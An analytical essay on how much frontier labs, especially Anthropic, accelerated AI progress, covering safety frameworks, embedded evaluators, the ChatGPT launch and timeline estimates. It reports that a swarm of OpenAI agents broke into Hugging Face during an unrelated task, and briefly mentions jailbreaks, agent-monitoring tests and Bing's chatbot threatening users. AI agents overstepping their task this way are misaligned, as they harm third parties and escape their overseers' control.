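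Governments account for much of this timing. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, and its guidance included a section on "responsible capability scaling". At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks in time for a third, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before that deadline. After waiting so long, it was probably not imitating Anthropic. But the governments were asking for a kind of document that METR and Anthropic had only recently introduced, so Anthropic probably influenced the late adopters through officials.

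There is little sign that the frameworks slowed anyone down. Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and he expects no frontier company to slow down much because of such a policy. METR's 2023 description suggested an escape clause, under which a lab could continue if rivals' progress made stopping pointless, provided the lab openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. That idea also spread, and in April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

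Anthropic loosened its safety promises when the time came to meet them. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. When Claude Opus 4 triggered ASL-3 in May 2025, the policy then in force had capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked the detailed warning signs Anthropic had originally promised, according to Obsolete. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. In the 2026 version, Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause alone and turned the strictest requirements into industry-wide recommendations.

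Karnofsky argues that the old promise was doing harm. If Anthropic had declared that a model had reached the next level, it would have had to stop or slow down on its own, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that no model had. He doesn't think their conclusions were unreasonable. But a rule that makes a lab stop when it finds danger gives the lab a reason not to find any, and that incentive would be even stronger at a company that cared less about safety.

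The policy did change safety work inside Anthropic. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, the company wouldn't have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) on questions about chemical and biological weapons. The policy also led Anthropic to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, so that copying a model would take a thief longer. That could affect the pace of AI progress indirectly, since model theft is a form of spillover. Karnofsky doubts, though, that protecting the models themselves was always the best use of the security team's effort.

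When one lab skips a practice, other labs can learn that they may skip it too. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. That December DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model whose documentation didn't mention pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that this helps American companies that want to cut corners, since they can point out that dangerous models will exist anyway.

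### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work within a lab and check its safety practices. Labs had been moving toward this arrangement for some time. METR had already run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

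In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an unrelated task. On September 12, after this accident, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Only Altman is reported to have matched the pledge on evaluators.

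Agreeing on terms was harder. Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic grew more open as the talks went on, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On October 14, METR published its proposed terms, which included private interviews with staff. Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on November 16. The four organisations assess different things, which thezvi details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

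| | Anthropic, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A narrow agreed topic for each |
| Duration | Continuing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Contact with staff | Staff may share information as with a colleague, with some exceptions | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who lack prior approval |
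| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors can't read the company's internal messages and have far less access than employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

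Altman's pledge is about as clear a case of copying as this subject offers, since he made the same promise on the same day. The programme OpenAI set up has more than one cause. California sued the company in the same week as the agreements, citing the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under a White House accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement left out Altman's pledge. After such an accident, OpenAI would probably have let in some outside reviewers anyway. Anthropic contributed the standard of employee-like access, which critics now hold OpenAI to.

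Amodei argues that evaluators make it possible to verify a lab's promise to slow down. Their effect on the pace of research therefore depends on whether labs make such promises and keep them. Evaluators could also speed up rivals by carrying ideas between companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally withholds the design of its models for this reason, since evaluators may also work for competitors, and that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

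Evaluators' publications can also affect pace. METR's acceleration study is an example, although McCandlish described it as separate from the embedded programme. It led to calls for regulation, but it also gave every rival an independent finding that using AI heavily in research had probably benefited Anthropic.

### The race to the top and its critics

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", meaning that it gets other companies to compete on safety by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to have this influence, and that its rivals respond by racing in the same direction. They may copy its safety policies, but they can also see that it trained stronger models and attracted customers, and they have a better commercial reason to copy that.

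Some critics in the AI safety community argue that Anthropic's founders have moderately accelerated AI progress since their time at OpenAI, where several of them worked on scaling laws and GPT-3 and published the results. In these critics' view, the most influential practice the founders spread was training the largest model that the available chips allow.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, supports part of this charge. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as large-scale. Some colleagues wanted to grow more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the model immediately, so that its lead would leave time for safety work. The GPT-3 paper led researchers at Google and Meta to ask for the computing power to build similar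 models. DeepMind shifted resources towards the approach, but senior leaders at Google and Meta held back until the release of ChatGPT persuaded them.

Amodei accepts that the tension is real and that Anthropic has made many mistakes. He replies that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds an unsafe kind. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and he believes the industry is safer than it would be without the company. thezvi answers that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. Neither offers a way to measure how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, and without that nobody can compare the harm with the good.

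Two more cases bear on Amodei's view that a leading company does more than a trailing one to raise other companies' standards. Anthropic was about six months from matching GPT-4 when it published its scaling policy in September 2023, and within 17 months seven other companies had policies of their own. In 2026, when Anthropic was at or near the front, Altman matched its pledge on evaluators within a day, but two months later OpenAI delivered something much narrower. These are only two cases, and governments played a part in both, but they give little reason to think that being ahead gets rivals to do much more than make promises sooner.

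## The case that public releases matter most

People who think public releases matter most point to how companies have behaved. Google's researchers invented the transformer, and by 2022 the company had a capable chatbot of its own. Neither this work nor OpenAI's GPT-3 paper persuaded Google's leaders to reorganise around language models, but ChatGPT, which anyone could use for free, did so in less than a month. On this view, executives, investors and students who would never read a technical paper learn what the technology can do from a successful product. Money and recruits follow, and rivals release products they had been waiting to perfect.

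### ChatGPT and its rivals' responses

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with little publicity. It gained a million users within five days and a hundred million monthly users within two months, according to Halpern's *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (2023).

Google's management declared a "code red" in December. Grant and Metz reported in The New York Times that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups. The company reassigned staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products before a conference in May. Google already had LaMDA, a chatbot that could rival ChatGPT, but had good reasons to hold it back. Chatbots make things up, which could damage the brand, and a user who gets a direct answer has less reason to click on an advertisement. Digital advertising brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue the year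 before.

On January 23, 2023, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, and the next day Microsoft put a new OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the event that "a race starts today" (NPR, 2023). He hoped Google would respond, and told an interviewer, "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023). Meta released its LLaMA models to researchers later that month. On March 14, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude. In April, Google merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind.

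All this happened while technology companies were cutting costs. *Big tech is making big AI promises in earnings calls* (Bove, 2023) found that AI was one area they were reluctant to cut. Amodei, whose company Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later in 2023 that Anthropic hadn't caused the big acceleration of the previous winter. He said Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else.

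### How early the launch was

Some of the events that followed ChatGPT's launch were already under way before it, so the launch didn't cause everything that came after. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) indicates that the two companies were in advanced funding talks by October 2022, about six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. There is also little sign of a ChatGPT premium in the reported price. Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023) describes a deal valuing OpenAI at $29 billion, including $10 billion of new money. Without the new money, the company was valued at $19 billion, and a share sale in 2021 had already implied a value of nearly $20 billion.

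Google might soon have released a chatbot even without ChatGPT. In October 2025 Pichai said that "in a different world" it would probably have done so a few months later, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He said LaMDA still had many problems in 2022, and that ChatGPT excited him because he knew "the window had shifted". Pichai has an interest in saying that Google wasn't far behind, but his account fits the usual argument for the importance of releases, which is that ChatGPT changed what the public would accept from Google more than it changed what Google could build.

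The best evidence on timing comes from inside OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) draws on four people familiar with the decision to release a chatbot. OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told staff to get one out as quickly as possible, which gave them about two weeks.

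If OpenAI would otherwise have launched ChatGPT in March as planned, the rumours brought the launch forward by about fifteen weeks. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022 but held it back for safety research, so the company seems to have hastened the most influential launch in the field's history without releasing Claude.

### Ten billion dollars

The most careful attempt to estimate how much time the launch cut from AI development is in the comments under Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Christiano had led safety work on language models at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed with him about how much that work had sped up AI.

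Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He thought most of the increase would come from Google's internal spending and from investment across the industry. He was not referring to Microsoft's $10 billion investment.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT had made an impact because people had badly underestimated language models. He said they would have found out eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out, so it made more sense to ask how much spending the launch had brought forward, and by how long. He also suspected that Habryka was using a method that would assign shares of influence adding up to more than the total. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the transformer and the GPT-3 release could each be credited with the same boom.

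Habryka then checked his $10 billion guess against total AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. About $100 billion of that went to start-ups and other new organisations, and the rest was spent inside large companies. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, depending on the market and on which products took off. He attributed half of that variation to products, which is a quarter of the total, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT had to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion, which seemed reasonable to him for the most successful AI product so far.

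Christiano came to accept the figure on these terms. He also corrected his own objection about shares of influence. The variances of independent causes add, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because a hundred times 10² equals 100². A $10 billion effect therefore accounts for only 1% of the variance. Another commenter pointed out that counterfactual effects can add up to more than the total. For example, if two founders would each have given up without the other, each made the whole difference.

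### From dollars to weeks

Christiano and Habryka agreed on the money but disagreed widely about how much sooner it would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Christiano noted that $10 billion was 2% to 5% of Habryka's total, and guessed that a rise of that size would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. If the rise lasted only a year, he expected less than a week. Including the launch's other effects, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

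He didn't show a calculation, but the growth rates used earlier give a similar answer. Suppose total spending on compute, for both training and experiments, rises permanently by 2% to 5%, and the target is three years away. The extra training compute saves two to six days. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, the extra research compute speeds up the development of better methods by about 1% to 2%, which saves another one to two weeks. The total saving is one to three weeks and would be larger for a more distant target.

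Habryka thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, while most AI investment pays for applications that do little to advance the frontier, so he gave the $10 billion three to five times the weight. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and expected the extra investment to attract more. These adjustments brought his estimate to 8 to 16 weeks.

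| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of all AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Weight on each dollar | 1 | 3–5 |
| Implied effect of the money | 1–2 weeks | 3–10 weeks |
| Effect of the whole launch | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the weight Habryka puts on each dollar. At the midpoints, Christiano's estimate for money alone is 1.5 weeks. Habryka's weight of four raises this to six weeks, and his other effects double it to twelve. Without the weight, his final estimate would be about three weeks, which is within Christiano's range. They differ much less on racing, since Christiano's allowance for other effects also raises his estimate, by about two-thirds.

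The weight depends on how much of the total is relevant. If only a quarter of the $200 billion to $500 billion advances frontier AI, then $10 billion aimed at the frontier is four times as large a share of the relevant spending as it is of the total. One commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high anyway, and guessed that the major companies would spend about $50 billion between them. The commenter reasoned that if four large companies each spent $50 billion, with two dollars of capital for every dollar of salary and an average salary of $300,000, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000. A smaller total makes $10 billion a larger share and brings the result of Christiano's method closer to Habryka's answer.

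In early February, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by another 50% after learning that analysts had called it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

### What investors did next

Habryka's total for start-ups was close to a later count by Stanford University's AI Index, which put private investment in AI companies at about $96 billion in 2023, slightly less than in 2022. But funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, rose roughly eightfold to about $25 billion. So in its first year ChatGPT seems to have redirected investment more than it increased the total, though rising interest rates were discouraging investors at the time.

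This supports Habryka's weighting better than his account of where the money would come from. The extra $22 billion for generative AI is more than twice his figure of $10 billion, and much of it went to companies training large models. But one launch can't be credited with the whole increase, because GPT-4 and the image generators also attracted investors, and some of it probably came from the Microsoft deal.

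Large companies took longer to increase their spending. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, roughly the same as in 2022, but around $400 billion in 2025. Reuters reported that by June 2026 OpenAI, valued at $29 billion in the Microsoft deal, was preparing to go public at around $1 trillion.

The $10 billion looks tiny next to these sums. But Christiano's point was about timing, so the size of the boom doesn't settle the argument. If OpenAI had waited until March 2023, the reaction to ChatGPT would have begun about fifteen weeks later. For Habryka's estimate to be right, that delay would have had to push AGI back by at least half as long, and by slightly more than the full delay at the top of his range. For Christiano's, the figure is between 7% and 27% of the delay. Christiano's range seems more plausible for a delay of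 that length, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 and Google was already building large models. Habryka could still be right if OpenAI's haste permanently changed how Google behaved, or if OpenAI would otherwise have waited much longer.

### Did human feedback make ChatGPT possible?

Christiano had a personal stake in the argument because he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training rewards the first model for producing such answers. Christiano began the project at OpenAI in 2017 as safety research. He had considered testing the idea with artificial feedback first, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use human feedback from the start.

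Habryka argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. If so, a safety technique had turned a research curiosity into a product and set off a race. He said that in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no lab focused on capabilities had built its own system for RLHF, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. DeepMind was another exception, having described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. But one of Sparrow's senior researchers was Geoffrey Irving, who had led the OpenAI team before Christiano, so Sparrow isn't evidence that a group with no ties to that team would have done the same.

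Christiano thought other changes mattered more. Earlier models were mainly for software developers, but OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users and made it easy for anyone to try. The underlying models had also improved a great deal since GPT-3. He expected training on examples of good conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. He also thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have found this method or something equally good.

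Two OpenAI models allowed a rough comparison of training with and without full RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that people rated highly. It used full RLHF for text-davinci-003, which it released days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons showing real but modest gains. One commenter found 002 unimpressive in small conversational tests and ChatGPT clearly better from its first day. Another thought ChatGPT was about as good as 003 but more annoying to use. Others suspected that 003 also differed in its original training data, in which case the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

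Habryka and Christiano disagreed about whether Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed the importance of RLHF. GeekWire reported at its launch that the chatbot used a more powerful OpenAI model than ChatGPT did, but within days it was insulting and threatening users, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Habryka relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had spent a few months training it with the best alternative to RLHF. He thought the result was commercially unviable, so RLHF had made the difference. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained it badly. The chatbot often repeated itself, but text-davinci-002 and early versions of LaMDA didn't, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data might explain the failure, but remained sceptical.

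OpenAI's figures suggest a middle position. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF. But after RLHF and other safety training, it was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. Another commenter under Christiano's post had guessed that RLHF does little for a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch largely on that basis. Fear of bad answers was one reason Google held back. So good behaviour was probably essential to ChatGPT's success, but the evidence doesn't show that only RLHF could have produced that behaviour.

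In a footnote added long after the post, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That would put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most, but outside the top ten.

### OpenAI's own forecasts

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI studied how the release might affect the AI race. The GPT-4 technical report uses the term "acceleration risk" for the danger that competition will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten AI timelines. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch.

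The company also recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting competitions, and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months and running a quieter publicity campaign than GPT-3's would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet has a limited effect, particularly when a product offers new abilities that anyone can use. For example, Altman announced ChatGPT in a tweet that simply invited people to try it, according to Fortune.

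OpenAI released GPT-4 without the extra six months. It didn't publish the forecasters' numbers or the signs they were asked to predict, and it called the method experimental, so nobody can compare their forecasts with Christiano's and Habryka's estimates in weeks. But the exercise shows that OpenAI took the release argument seriously when it had a strong commercial reason to dismiss it. A separate OpenAI analysis concluded that GPT-4's international impact would most likely come through greater demand for competing products in other countries.

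### Three to five months for Anthropic

In mid-2023 a commenter on the same forum estimated that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by three to five months. The commenter was replying to Holden Karnofsky, who had written that a successful and careful AI company could reduce the risks from AI. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

The estimate rested mainly on a guess that OpenAI had released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. The commenter argued that Google had hardly competed during the previous seven months, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have stayed longer at each level of capability. Each new feature also put pressure on rivals to find another. By then Claude could read about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, far more than ChatGPT could, and OpenAI would need something impressive in response.

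Karnofsky answered that it was a big leap to conclude that a product launched some months early would bring transformative AI forward by the same amount. He described two views of the investment that follows a launch. In the first, money and talent start to arrive when the public gets excited and then need a certain amount of time, so an earlier launch brings everything forward. In the second, investment depends on how capable the visible models are, so GPT-4 would have attracted roughly the same money in March 2023 whether or not ChatGPT had come before it. He expected the truth to lie between the two.

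Karnofsky also thought that the companies already active before ChatGPT contributed most of the progress between the two launches and had enough money to go at nearly full speed anyway. An earlier launch also alerted policymakers sooner, so anyone hopeful about regulation should subtract something for that. The commenter replied that earlier investment, talent and demand for chips compound, so the number of months gained by the product was a minimum for the overall speedup. Karnofsky couldn't see why, since nearly all of those things would happen at some point before transformative AI, and moving them forward by three months shouldn't bring its arrival forward by more than three months.

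The commenter's premise about ChatGPT was only a guess in 2023, but Reuters' account of the November rumours strongly supports it. The account doesn't provide such support for GPT-4, which OpenAI had been preparing for release since August 2022. Fifteen weeks is about three and a half months, so the full estimate is right only if almost every week gained on ChatGPT also brings transformative AI a week closer. Karnofsky's objections make that unlikely, and Christiano's range of one to four weeks is a better guess at how much acceleration Anthropic caused through ChatGPT. Anthropic's later releases would add to that acceleration.

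### Did Claude 3 break a promise?

Anthropic's early supporters believed it would avoid this kind of acceleration by training models good enough for serious safety research but letting other companies release the most capable ones first. On March 4, 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most of the common tests. Some of those supporters then accused the company of breaking its word.

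Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic, had got the impression from Amodei of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern talked to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in large models but release only its second-best ones to the public. Amodei had also said publicly, on a Future of Life Institute podcast in March 2022, that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead, build models far larger than other companies' or stir up excitement about the latest advances.

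Nobody produced a written promise from Anthropic not to advance the state of the art. One employee who had looked into the company's strategy before joining had never understood it to rule this out. Others thought the limits now came from its responsible scaling policy, which allowed Anthropic to advance the frontier as long as its safeguards kept up. Critics replied that Anthropic had never corrected the impression that it would hold back, and had benefited from the recruits and goodwill this attracted from people worried about racing. They also quoted a leaked investor pitch in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Gwern thought the two messages could be consistent, because a company can have the best model without releasing it.

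It was also unclear whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. Claude 3 Opus beat the original GPT-4's published scores, but a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 did better than Opus on every benchmark where both had results. Opus had a large lead over the original GPT-4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had published a GPQA score for the newer version.

A forum post written during the dispute considered how Claude 3 could have affected the pace of AI progress. It argued that if OpenAI responded by releasing its next model three months early, it would probably cut safety testing and product development, because cutting training would produce a worse model and defeat the purpose. The model would reach the public sooner, but the underlying research would not advance any faster. The author was more worried about OpenAI learning how Anthropic had improved its model,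 and thought this could shorten timelines by three months at worst.

OpenAI released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3 but didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, so there is little sign that Claude 3 sped up OpenAI's next generation of models. In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat GPT-4o on many benchmarks. After that, the idea that Anthropic's releases would stay behind its competitors' was no longer credible.

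### Later launches

Since then, labs have often responded to one another's products. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa.

In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 led Altman to declare a "code red". He told staff that OpenAI would release a reasoning model the following week and that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI evidently had the model already, so Google's launch could have changed when OpenAI released it but not when OpenAI built it.

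Other launches have changed what rivals work on, which can affect the frontier. People familiar with the decision told Reuters that Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. OpenAI put more resources into its coding agent, Codex, after Anthropic made a major update to its competing product, Claude Code, in late 2025. Coding agents also help labs with their own research, so the competition to sell them may speed up the development of the next models.

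## The case that one lab changes little

Google announced a rival to ChatGPT within ten weeks of its release because it already had the researchers, the chips and a working chatbot. Sceptics about any single lab's influence use cases like this to argue that AI advances when computing is cheap enough, investors are willing enough and enough people are working on the problem. They think these conditions roughly fix when each step happens, and that which company takes it first is partly luck.

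In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Christiano wrote that many people at OpenAI and elsewhere thought the arrival of dangerous AI depended mostly on hardware and on deep learning progress outside OpenAI. He only partly agreed. He thought OpenAI had sped up AI meaningfully and hadn't taken the downside of this seriously enough, although some of its staff had objected to particular decisions. But he also thought that OpenAI's critics on LessWrong greatly overestimated the effect. Some of them said that only DeepMind had been trying to build AGI before OpenAI, and Christiano thought that situation was too unstable to have lasted. One reader asked how anyone could justify the common view when so much deep learning progress happened inside OpenAI.

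### Chips, money and researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk put the argument into a formula. Output in AI depends on the stock of computing power, *K*, the number of people in relevant jobs, *L*, and a productivity term, *A*:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.20 × *L*^0.80

The exponents come from the share of spending that research organisations devote to pay, so they weren't chosen to fit AI's history. Computing power doubles about every two years, almost entirely because it gets cheaper. Its exponent is a fifth, so its growth alone doubles output every ten years, which is how fast AI papers and patents have grown. Researchers have four times the weight in the formula, but their numbers grow so slowly that cheaper computing drives most of the growth in output.

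The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much losing a lab would slow progress. Suppose a lab closes and its staff leave the field. If they were 1% of the relevant people, output falls by 0.8%. Scores on machine learning benchmarks, in Douglas and Verstyuk's data, double every two and a half to three years, so the field would make up the loss in about twelve days. If they were 10%, it would take about four months. The smaller share is more realistic for the broad group of workers that Douglas and Verstyuk count, and the larger one might suit the few thousand people who can train a frontier model. Most of the staff would find jobs at other labs, which would shorten both delays. However, the formula treats every researcher as average, and people who think labs matter would say that a leading lab's researchers are well above average.

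The formula also underpredicts recent progress on benchmarks. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI's share of all computing has grown. They point out that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Cheaper chips alone can't explain that shift. Companies chose to buy more chips for AI, and a lab that shows what the chips can do may influence that choice.

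Money has become a tighter limit on AI progress as models have grown. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more expensive models, and that the price of running frontier models has risen between threefold and eighteenfold a year. At that rate, a company with a good idea but too little money can do little with it. This supports the view that capital sets the pace, though someone still has to persuade investors to provide it.

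### Discoveries made more than once

If conditions set the pace, different groups should often make the same discovery at about the same time. Historians of science have long known that they do. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently.

In AI, separate groups have published similar methods within months of each other. In December 2013, two researchers in Amsterdam published the variational autoencoder, a way of training a network to generate new images, and a DeepMind team published essentially the same method less than a month later. OpenAI's first GPT, from June 2018, showed that a model trained on large amounts of ordinary text could then learn many language tasks with little additional training. Two other groups had published versions of that idea in January and February, and Google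 followed with BERT in October. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a similar training method the same day.

Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. The Amsterdam and DeepMind teams published too close together for either to have copied the other. DeepSeek and Moonshot both worked in the months after OpenAI had shown with o1 that the approach worked, so their coincidence is weak evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI. For the same reason, the short gaps between leading labs are also weak evidence.

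Published duplicates are also a biased sample. Once a lab announces a result, others stop looking for it, so many near-duplicates never appear. That makes discoveries look less replaceable than they are. But the published record has only one discoverer whether rivals were a month from the same result or nowhere near it, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

The history of scaling laws is harder to reconcile with the view that one lab changes little. Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published similar scaling curves in December 2017, two years before OpenAI's better-known paper, so the finding didn't depend on OpenAI. Yet Baidu didn't announce a language model of GPT-3's size until December 2021, nineteen months after GPT-3. OpenAI's contribution was to trust the curves enough to spend millions of dollars acting on them, and there is much less evidence that someone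 else was about to do that.

### What AI researchers think

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading venues. One question bears directly on the sceptics' case. It asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, or progress in algorithms.

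Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. This considerably strengthens the sceptics' case, because if losing half of the world's research effort would have mattered less than a slower fall in computing costs, losing one lab's share should hardly have mattered.

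But the differences were modest, and opinions about every input varied widely. Respondents credited all five inputs with a substantial contribution, and Grace and colleagues concluded that the fairly even spread "cuts against a common narrative" in which cheap computing is the dominant cause. They also received far more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected. An answer of 100% means that halving a single input would have stopped AI progress, so they warned that some people may have misread the question. The version published in a journal in October 2025 kept the result about computing costs and the warning, but left out the ranking of the bottom two inputs and the remark about the common narrative.

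The question's wording may also have affected the ranking. For computing, it asked respondents to imagine costs falling about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs fall 32-fold in a decade, half as far is a 5.7-fold fall, which leaves computing almost six times as expensive as it would otherwise have been. For funding or effort, respondents only had to imagine half as much.

On the same logarithmic reading, algorithms should have ranked higher. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from more than 200 evaluations that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fifteen times in ten years. Losing half of those halvings would have raised the compute needed about 180-fold. Even at the slow end of their 90% interval, with a halving every 22 months, it would have risen 6.6-fold, a slightly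 larger loss than the one from more expensive chips. Either the respondents underrated algorithms, or they reasoned that researchers need cheap computing to find better algorithms.

The survey is also a weak guide to frontier labs. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and those in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average. It took place a year before the first well-known reasoning model came out.

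### Where better algorithms come from

Kaplan's statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains counts against the view that chips set the pace. It counts less if better algorithms themselves depend on chips, as some recent evidence suggests.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that over ten years better algorithms made compute more than 10,000 times as efficient, while the amount of compute grew by a factor of 10 million. By the paper's extrapolations, two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The first was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The second was a correction that DeepMind published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. OpenAI's scaling paper had led labs to build models that were too large for the amount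 of text they trained on, and DeepMind showed that a smaller model trained on more text did better for the same compute.

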